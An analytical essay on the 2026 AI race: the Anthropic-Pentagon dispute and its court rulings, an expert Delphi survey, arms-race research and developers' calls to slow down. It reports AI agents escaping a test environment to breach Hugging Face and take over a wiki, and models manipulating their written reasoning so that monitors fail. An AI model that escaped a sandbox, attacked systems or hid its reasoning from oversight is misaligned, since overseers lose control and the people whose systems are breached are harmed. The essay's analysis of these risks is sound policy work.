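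Anthropic refused the demand on February 26. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, the company learned the next morning that Hegseth's team was ready to make an important concession on the contract's wording, but the talks still failed. The dispute centred on the collection of bulk data on Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously applied only to foreign companies, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

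The armed forces could not stop using Claude immediately. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of March 4 that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. Two days later, the department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove it.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9 because the government had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on March 26, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its public refusal. On August 27 the court set aside the designation made under the narrower law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech.

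The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, ruling for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post, quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

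Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" in Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". As a side effect, the deployment policy behind the 30-day rule made the military depend on the continuing choices of the company that trains the model, because it needed the newest version every few months. That dependence gives the government a reason to control those choices.

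Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covered deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own conditions. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and made a similar argument about the risk to other companies, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

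### How rivals responded

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" in classified systems on February 23, the day before the ultimatum. Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal* reports that OpenAI had already accepted the same phrase for the Pentagon's general AI service after months of internal debate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened new talks on February 25. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he urged the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a risk and said that OpenAI also opposed mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its technology with autonomous weapons. OpenAI still signed a deal within hours of the ban.

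OpenAI claimed to have secured all the protections Anthropic had wanted and more, a claim Duffy questioned in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Whatever terms OpenAI got, the Pentagon had more bargaining power because it could replace Anthropic. If every leading developer had refused, Hegseth would have had to accept their limits, use a weaker model or try to compel them. But each company could expect a competitor to take the contract if it held out alone.

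The table separates what the documents and events establish from what they only suggest.

| Possible link | Evidence | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry to deployment | Hegseth's strategy called for speed in an "AI arms race" and required "any lawful use" | That fear of China led to the ultimatum |
| Deployment to pressure on developers | The appeals court relied on the department's need for new versions of Claude | That a less dependent department would have accepted limits |
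| Developer race to deployment | xAI and OpenAI accepted military work as Anthropic refused it | That fear of losing ground to competitors was their reason |

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) linked the demand to Hegseth's wish to adopt AI faster than adversaries such as China. That fits his strategy, but the reasons Bot Mutiny quotes from the court's opinion concern the department's control over Claude and do not mention China. A military buyer might want such control even without a rival power, particularly just before a war with Iran.

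Domestic politics may explain more than rivalry with China does. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over an attempt to override state AI laws. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the Pentagon disliked the company's "general political vibe" and wanted to destroy its business. Judge Lin's finding of probable retaliation supports that view, although the appeals court rejected it for the designation under review. The Pentagon could have switched to a more obliging supplier by cancelling the contract. The ban on contractors went much further, and is easier to explain as punishment or a warning to other companies than as a response to China.

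Anthropic risked a large contract and its business with military suppliers by refusing to drop its limits on military use, so revenue does not readily explain the refusal. The company may have kept those limits while dropping its commitment to pause because it had less to lose by keeping them. The limits affected one customer and a few uses of Claude, whereas a long pause would have put its whole position in the industry at risk.

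### When competition rewards care

Anthropic's refusal also brought it some customers. AINews' *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that ChatGPT uninstallations rose 295 percent after OpenAI's deal and that downloads of the Claude app also increased. OpenAI then revised its contract to clarify the restrictions on domestic surveillance and intelligence agency access. People who delete an app in protest may soon reinstall it, and experts were also questioning OpenAI's contract. Still, OpenAI made the revision after customers had a more cautious competitor to switch to.

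In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how hiring can spread responsible practices between AI companies. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once several candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer, but Amodei offers no figures and his company benefits from the account. He also accepts that companies face real commercial pressure to be less safe, and that Anthropic can best raise other companies' standards when it leads, which itself speeds up the field.

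The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for the reports OpenAI introduced in 2025. Governments deserve some of the credit, because 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union later legally required similar documents from frontier developers.

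Investors may reward caution too. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause of at least six weeks in training its next model, and its shares rose about 7 percent at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so some buyers may have been betting on a more powerful model rather than a safer company.

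Competition seems to spread precautions most easily when they place little burden on companies. Anthropic found its existing protections manageable to introduce alone, and some other companies copied its classifiers for biological weapons. It gave up its promise of much stronger security because it thought the burden too great without collective action. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to try to match any competitor's better safeguard, but only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, and it does not commit to delay.

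## 2026: What expert surveys and conflict research can show

Anthropic's dealings with its competitors and the Pentagon show how the three pressures can affect one company's decisions, but not how large the resulting danger is or whether other companies and countries behave the same way. Surveys of specialists and the history of arms races provide broader evidence.

### What 272 experts expected

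*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 risks over the next five years, but experts rated only the risks they knew about. Sixty-eight participants said they had expertise in "competitive dynamics".

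For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average answers for the four risks with the highest severity scores.

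| Risk | Severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |

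The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These thresholds differ greatly in severity. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, this would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. The 16.6 percent is therefore the chance that an AI race will cause any of these harms, not only a million deaths.

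The figures may also be too high. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. When all the participants picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

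The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three risks in the table. But the 7 percent estimate assumes that companies and governments have already adopted these measures, and the study didn't cover how likely they were to do so. People who believe the pressures compound doubt that they would, because they expect fear of rivals to keep each company or country from adopting them.

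### What the experts wrote about the links

The experts' comments reveal more about links than their scores do. One expert revised their scores after deciding that severe outcomes could result from competitors cutting corners, deploying too early or rushing into AI that improves itself. The same expert thought competition might worsen geopolitical tensions "or vice versa", but didn't explain how.

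The expert who linked the race to lobbying for deregulation added that a change in political climate can alter the priorities of a government's AI institute, and gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an example. Another expert put the chance of a catastrophe from poor governance at 40 percent and called governance failures a direct cause of racing. Together, these comments describe a feedback loop in which competing companies lobby against rules, and weak rules leave them freer to race. The study's organisers similarly warned that developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility for reducing AI risks, could weaken together instead of making up for each other's failures.

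Other comments were more hopeful. One expert suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company to police its members and set minimum standards. They would have reason to join because a serious accident at one company could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The same expert was less sure that countries could cooperate in this way. The organisers published only a selection of comments, so we cannot tell how many participants shared any of these views.

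The scores can't separate the three pressures because the study's definition of competitive dynamics includes all of them. It covers companies and "state-like actors" that develop, deploy and apply AI quickly to gain an economic or strategic advantage. An expert worried about OpenAI racing Anthropic and one worried about the United States racing China would both have put their concern under this heading.

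Competition also differs in kind from a cyberattack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition often acts through other mechanisms, for instance by leading developers to test less or release a model earlier, and that researchers have to establish its effects in each setting. If a developer rushes out a model that helps someone build a weapon, an expert could count the resulting disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons. Adding the three percentages together could therefore count it three times.

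### When two risks rise together

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. In a footnote, the organisers caution against concluding from this that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they didn't estimate the chance of several catastrophes together and thought the outcomes were probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent and 10 percent if they always occurred together.

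Correlation alone doesn't show that one risk makes another worse. Take two risks: a disastrous accident with an AI model that its developer released too early, and a disastrous cyberattack by criminals using AI. Suppose AI has an even chance of improving quickly or slowly. If progress is slow, neither disaster happens. If it is fast, each has a 40 percent chance, and neither affects the other. Overall, each disaster has a 20 percent chance, and the chance of both is 8 percent, twice what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

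Suppose instead that the accident helps cause the cyberattack, perhaps because criminals obtain the faulty model. The chance of the accident is still 20 percent. The chance of the attack is 40 percent if the accident happens and 15 percent if it doesn't.

| | Fast progress causes both | The accident makes the attack more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the attack | 20% | 20% |
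| Chance of both | 8% | 8% |
| Chance of the attack if better testing prevents the accident | 20% | 15% |

An expert would give the same answers for the first three rows in both cases. Only the last row shows whether the accident contributes to the attack, because it describes what happens when somebody intervenes. Even a Delphi study that estimated joint probabilities would therefore leave open the main question about compounding.

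A claim that one risk causes another also needs a plausible mechanism. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the familiar one, in which a careful company or country risks falling behind a less careful rival. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the science, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues write only that companies and countries "may face" this trade-off, and don't estimate how often they sacrifice safety to keep up. They also found little evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the common safety measures that several developers have adopted voluntarily.

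Their account of deployment describes a clearer case of amplification. A small number of models now support services in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single fault can cause failures in all of them at once. A race that made serious faults more likely would therefore do more harm as adoption spread. Researchers could check this by recording how many organisations each fault disrupts.

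### From small wars to great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, examines whether the catastrophic risk from other wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict. It concludes that the evidence favours the hypotheses that these smaller wars make a great-power war more likely and increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It treats a third hypothesis, that they increase the expected harm from losing control of AI, as speculative. The paper doesn't measure the risk from great-power conflict, so it can't give a ratio between the two risks.

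The evidence is strongest on the spread of military technology. Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone footage and identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Iran uses lessons from its drones' performance in Ukraine to improve the systems it gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah. As drones proved effective, armed forces elsewhere spent more on autonomous weapons and defences against them. This supports the claim that deployment increases rivalry, although, according to the paper, much of the spending may have little to do with any particular war.

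Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but those reports date from 2025, after most of the increase, so the timing does not support attributing most of it to training in Ukraine. According to the paper, the knowledge transferred so far has been human skill, not AI.

The next step, from an arms race to a war between great powers, is much less certain. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars grew into a war between the superpowers, which the paper attributes to successful crisis management rather than a lack of danger. Between 1977 and 1984, for example, American early warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms. The absence of a superpower war is compatible with some danger. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 2 percent chance of growing into one,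 there would still be a 45 percent chance that none did. If the chance were 10 percent each time, that figure would fall to about 1.5 percent.

The paper models escalation by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. If AI raised the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent, the risk would double. If it also made great powers twice as likely to join on opposite sides, the risk would quadruple. The researchers did not observe this amplification, which follows from their decision to multiply the quantities. They judge only whether each quantity is likely to rise or fall, and warn readers not to assume that the changes are large.

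The effects could also offset each other. A great power that can deny its part in a proxy war may find it easier both to join and to back down. Drones may favour defenders, since they have inflicted very heavy losses on massed tank attacks in Ukraine, and a strong defence gives both sides less reason to strike first. The paper also gives weight to Scharre's objection that military AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race.

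Most importantly for compounding, the paper doesn't model how its pathways affect one another. Its separate assessments understate the total danger if the pathways reinforce each other, but may count the same danger twice if the pathways have a common cause. The spread of AI capabilities, for instance, appears in both the arms-race and terrorism pathways. The researchers don't estimate which error is larger.

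### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have argued about this since Michael Wallace, whose definition Scharre used, compared disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not. Critics objected that he had split the world wars into many separate cases, and that others could not reproduce his measure of an arms race. Paul Diehl's 1983 reanalysis found a difference too small to rule out chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried several measures and lists of disputes and found a statistically significant link with all of them. The table includes one of her comparisons.

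| Researcher | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's data, most of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars began without an arms race, even though the figures make arms races look dangerous.

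A study of disputes can also miss the wars that arms races prevent. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argued that earlier research couldn't separate deterrence from escalation for this reason. Suppose 100 pairs of countries race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 20 disputes and the other pairs have 40, but each group has 5 wars, so racing pairs are no more likely to go to war. A researcher who looked only at disputes would still find that racing doubled the risk of war, from 12.5 to 25 percent, because the racing pairs had half as many disputes.

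Existing relations between the countries also matter. A 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, found that arms races are most dangerous between established rivals. Two countries on good terms can both buy new weapons without either feeling threatened, but between rivals the same purchases may confirm what each already suspects, which would be a case of amplification.

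But hostility could cause both the arms race and the war, just as fast progress caused both disasters in the earlier example. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) therefore called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the build-up itself led a government to attack, and indirect if, for example, the build-up strengthened politicians who later chose war. It would be spurious if the countries would have fought without the build-up.

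More recent research on military spending suggests the opposite. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years and compared each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of permanent features such as a hostile neighbour. It found that higher spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12 percent increase in spending was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later, a fall from about 26 to 25.5 percent for an average country. Because countries often arm when they expect to fight, the method should have made spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run increase is good evidence against a large effect.

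Still, this doesn't refute the finding about rivals, because most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars and a country can spend more without being in an arms race. When Benmelech and Monteiro studied pairs of countries, they had only 61 conflicts, and spending was linked to less conflict only if they included indirect fighting, such as support for the other country's enemies. Military spending could be harmless or even protective for most countries but dangerous when two rivals race, and an average over all countries would hide that difference.

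### How to measure compounding

Researchers could measure amplification by comparing the effect of changing one pressure when another is strong with the effect when it is weak. A new Delphi study could do this by describing four possible futures and asking experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in each. The answers below are invented.

| | Calm relations between states | Intense rivalry between states |
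|---|---|---|
| Weak competition among developers | 4% | 7% |
| Strong competition among developers | 8% | 16% |

Starting from 4 percent, rivalry alone adds 3 points and competition alone adds 4. If the effects only added up, the chance with both would be 11 percent. The experts' answer of 16 percent would mean they expected the combination to add another 5 points. Organisers could randomly assign each expert to one future, so that nobody adjusted their answers to fit a theory. Including fast and slow deployment would require eight futures and more participants. The survey would still measure only what experts believe.

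To measure behaviour, researchers could repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment with half of the pairs playing for opposing teams and half of the players earning money from customers during the game. If team rivalry made people take more risks mainly when they also had customers to win, the two pressures would be amplifying each other, at least among volunteers playing for small sums.

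Evidence about real companies would be more convincing but harder to get. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers often keep private their internal test results and the safety problems they find. If developers had to report how long they tested each model, researchers could study how they react to a rival's release. Suppose developers with a close Chinese competitor cut testing from 60 days to 40 after a strong Chinese model came out, while developers without one cut it from 60 to 52. If both groups would otherwise have made the same cut, having a close competitor would account for 12 of the 20 days. Researchers could repeat the comparison when relations between the two countries were better. A smaller effect at that time would suggest that rivalry between states makes developers react more strongly to competition.

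A feedback loop takes longer to study because researchers have to follow an effect all the way round it. They could start with a change that has little to do with the race, such as a court ruling that delays the use of AI in one country's armed forces. They would then check whether the rival country slowed its own military programmes, whether developers in both countries felt less pressure, and whether the first country's armed forces then adopted AI more slowly than the ruling required. If that further delay was much smaller than the original one, the loop would be real, but its effects would fade rather than grow.

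## July to December 2026: Developers ask to be slowed down

In the second half of 2026, leading AI developers warned that the technology was advancing too fast and asked governments to help slow it. These months are the closest thing so far to a test of whether the three pressures can be eased together. If competition and rivalry drive the pace, developers should ask for limits that bind everyone, hesitate to slow down alone, and meet resistance from officials who worry about China, and all three happened. But a company that only wanted to look responsible might give similar warnings, so the developers' commitments and actions are better evidence.

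### An offer with a condition

Anthropic moved first, in June. Its *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure overstates the gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

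People still chose the research goals, but Claude was getting better at that kind of judgement too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the best model's step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' step only about 20 percent of the time.

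Deployment can therefore intensify the race between developers even without outside customers. A developer that uses its own model for research may finish the next one sooner. A small lead could then grow into a large one, which makes developers more afraid of falling behind.

Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought a pause would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other purposes.

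This offer committed Anthropic to very little, since it depended on means of verification that nobody had yet built. Anthropic did promise to work on them and to talk with policymakers and other companies. It admitted that it could pause alone immediately, but argued that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which company was in front. It had used similar reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment in February.

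In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training.

### What 1,200 employees asked for

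A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatories on July 28, of whom 867 gave their names. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published the next day, gave a total of 1,224.

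The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. He also noted that Elon Musk's AI company was missing. That absence may matter more than the percentages, because one unwilling developer can make the others afraid to slow down.

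The statement did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and it did not commit its signatories to anything. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that they "don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or at least 90 percent, and argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed in the same way about its safety. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign.

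The signatories' account of the developers' situation is closer to a stag hunt than to the classic prisoner's dilemma that Axios called it. In a stag hunt, a developer would slow down if it were certain that its rivals would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Anthropic had said it expected to stop if others did. If they meant this, reliable verification could make a slowdown possible without heavy penalties. However, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying that it was willing to cooperate, so these statements alone don't show which game the developers are in.

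### Two essays in September

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had relied heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This method was becoming less reliable because models could do more without writing anything down and were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

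Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directed its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he did not think greatly accelerating the research was the right thing for the field to do collectively, at least in the short term. This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects a developer's choice of research, since Pachocki was explaining OpenAI's priorities as its chief scientist and had little to gain from admitting that they conflicted with his view of what the field should do.

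His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI, which is another instance of the security dilemma. He insisted that this need must not excuse recklessness.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he gave no threshold or date. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. Two days after the essay, it announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

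Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first.

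| Step | Who would have to act | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access | Each frontier developer | To begin immediately, whatever its rivals did |
| Set common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Developers and governments in democratic countries | Nothing binding before the others agreed |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Nothing, because governments would have to negotiate |

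The evaluators would examine both Anthropic's finished models and how it trained them. They would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. This would not slow AI development by itself, but it would help provide the reliable detection that cooperation requires in RAND's model, because a rival could learn from someone other than Anthropic whether Anthropic was keeping a promise.

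Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two of work on alignment while the United States kept its lead. Those two aims are hard to combine if only democratic countries slow down. He later estimated that American developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If China kept its present pace, a one-year American delay would erase even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would put the United States behind. The second step can therefore achieve both aims only if China also slows down, whether by agreement or because it has fewer chips or fewer American advances to copy.

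Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and would also give external evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk had a business reason to be friendly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Altman's promise of access was the most useful of these replies because outsiders could check whether he kept it.

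### Why officials and critics objected

The strongest resistance in Washington came from people who thought China would keep developing AI. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited China when he rejected a moratorium that month. Their argument applies to an American pause that China does not match, but it is weaker against the July statement, which asked the government to help find out whether an international slowdown was possible.

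The administration was already delaying some AI products. During the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had OpenAI stagger another release. These measures delayed customers' access, not research, so they were not the kind of pause Bessent rejected. But the government, despite its fear of losing to China, did intervene when it thought a model was dangerous enough.

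David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, objected that the companies were already free to slow down. He was right that each company could do so alone, as Anthropic had conceded in June, but the companies fear doing that and say they would prefer to slow down together. A joint slowdown is legally riskier, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Lawfare warned that even a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe might be illegal.

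An exemption from antitrust law could solve that problem, but it could also help large companies protect themselves from competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. It would still need protection against lobbying by the companies it covered.

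Several critics saw Amodei's plan as a way to keep Anthropic ahead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it would stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, and Trent argued that pacing protects an established business from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could worsen the dangers, but did not trust the industry to police itself.

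A slowdown that freezes everyone's position does favor the leader, as would restrictions on open-weight models or tests that small companies could not afford. The charge is weaker when a rule applies first to the most capable model, because competitors could catch up while the leader waited. Anthropic's motives are therefore a reason to examine each rule separately, but not to reject every limit it supports.

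*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a separate objection to the outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only publish a report depends on customers, investors or officials to react. If none of them do, a developer could be completely open about its risks and still keep racing.

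Chinese commentators saw the call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei gave them some grounds for this, since he wanted more time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". On the same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Under an agreement on these terms, China would have to accept limits while it was behind, and American export controls would make it harder to catch up. A country in that position needs a reason to agree, such as a share of the benefits or protection from a danger it also fears. Amodei wanted negotiations to start with agreements that served everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

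### Talks between governments

Trump hosted President Xi Jinping for a state visit on September 24 and 25. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but set no limits on development. At the end of November, Amodei nonetheless praised the reporting channel and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation.

The hotline could help keep accidents in the developer race from worsening geopolitical rivalry. If agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the accident for an official attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But American officials might not know the cause in time to explain it. After the July break-in, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Governments would probably need rapid reports from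 developers for the hotline to be of much use.

It would also need honest reports of incidents. Researchers found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. A developer has a commercial reason to hide such incidents, and a government that fears falling behind may prefer not to tell its rival about them. Outside evaluators would help with this too, because they could report incidents the developer hides.

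Britain proposed a broader agreement on November 30. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must remain in control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. It would not limit how fast developers could improve their models, although common rules on disclosure could make a later limit easier to verify.

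According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. The developers hesitate in a similar way, since each hopes for common rules before it accepts a burden of its own. Britain could instead pass some of the same rules at home, which would give other governments an example to study.

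### Fourteen days

By late November, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees were asking whether their companies should release their newest models at all. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

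Keeping models private would slow their spread to customers, but the developer could still use them to build their successors. Rivals and governments would also know less about a developer's best model, and Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can conceal new capabilities. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. The companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block releases and internal training, which partly answers Karpf's objection that evaluators lack power. The other principles would require outside evaluators, a waiting period before a new model could help build the next, and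 thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model until its safety had caught up.

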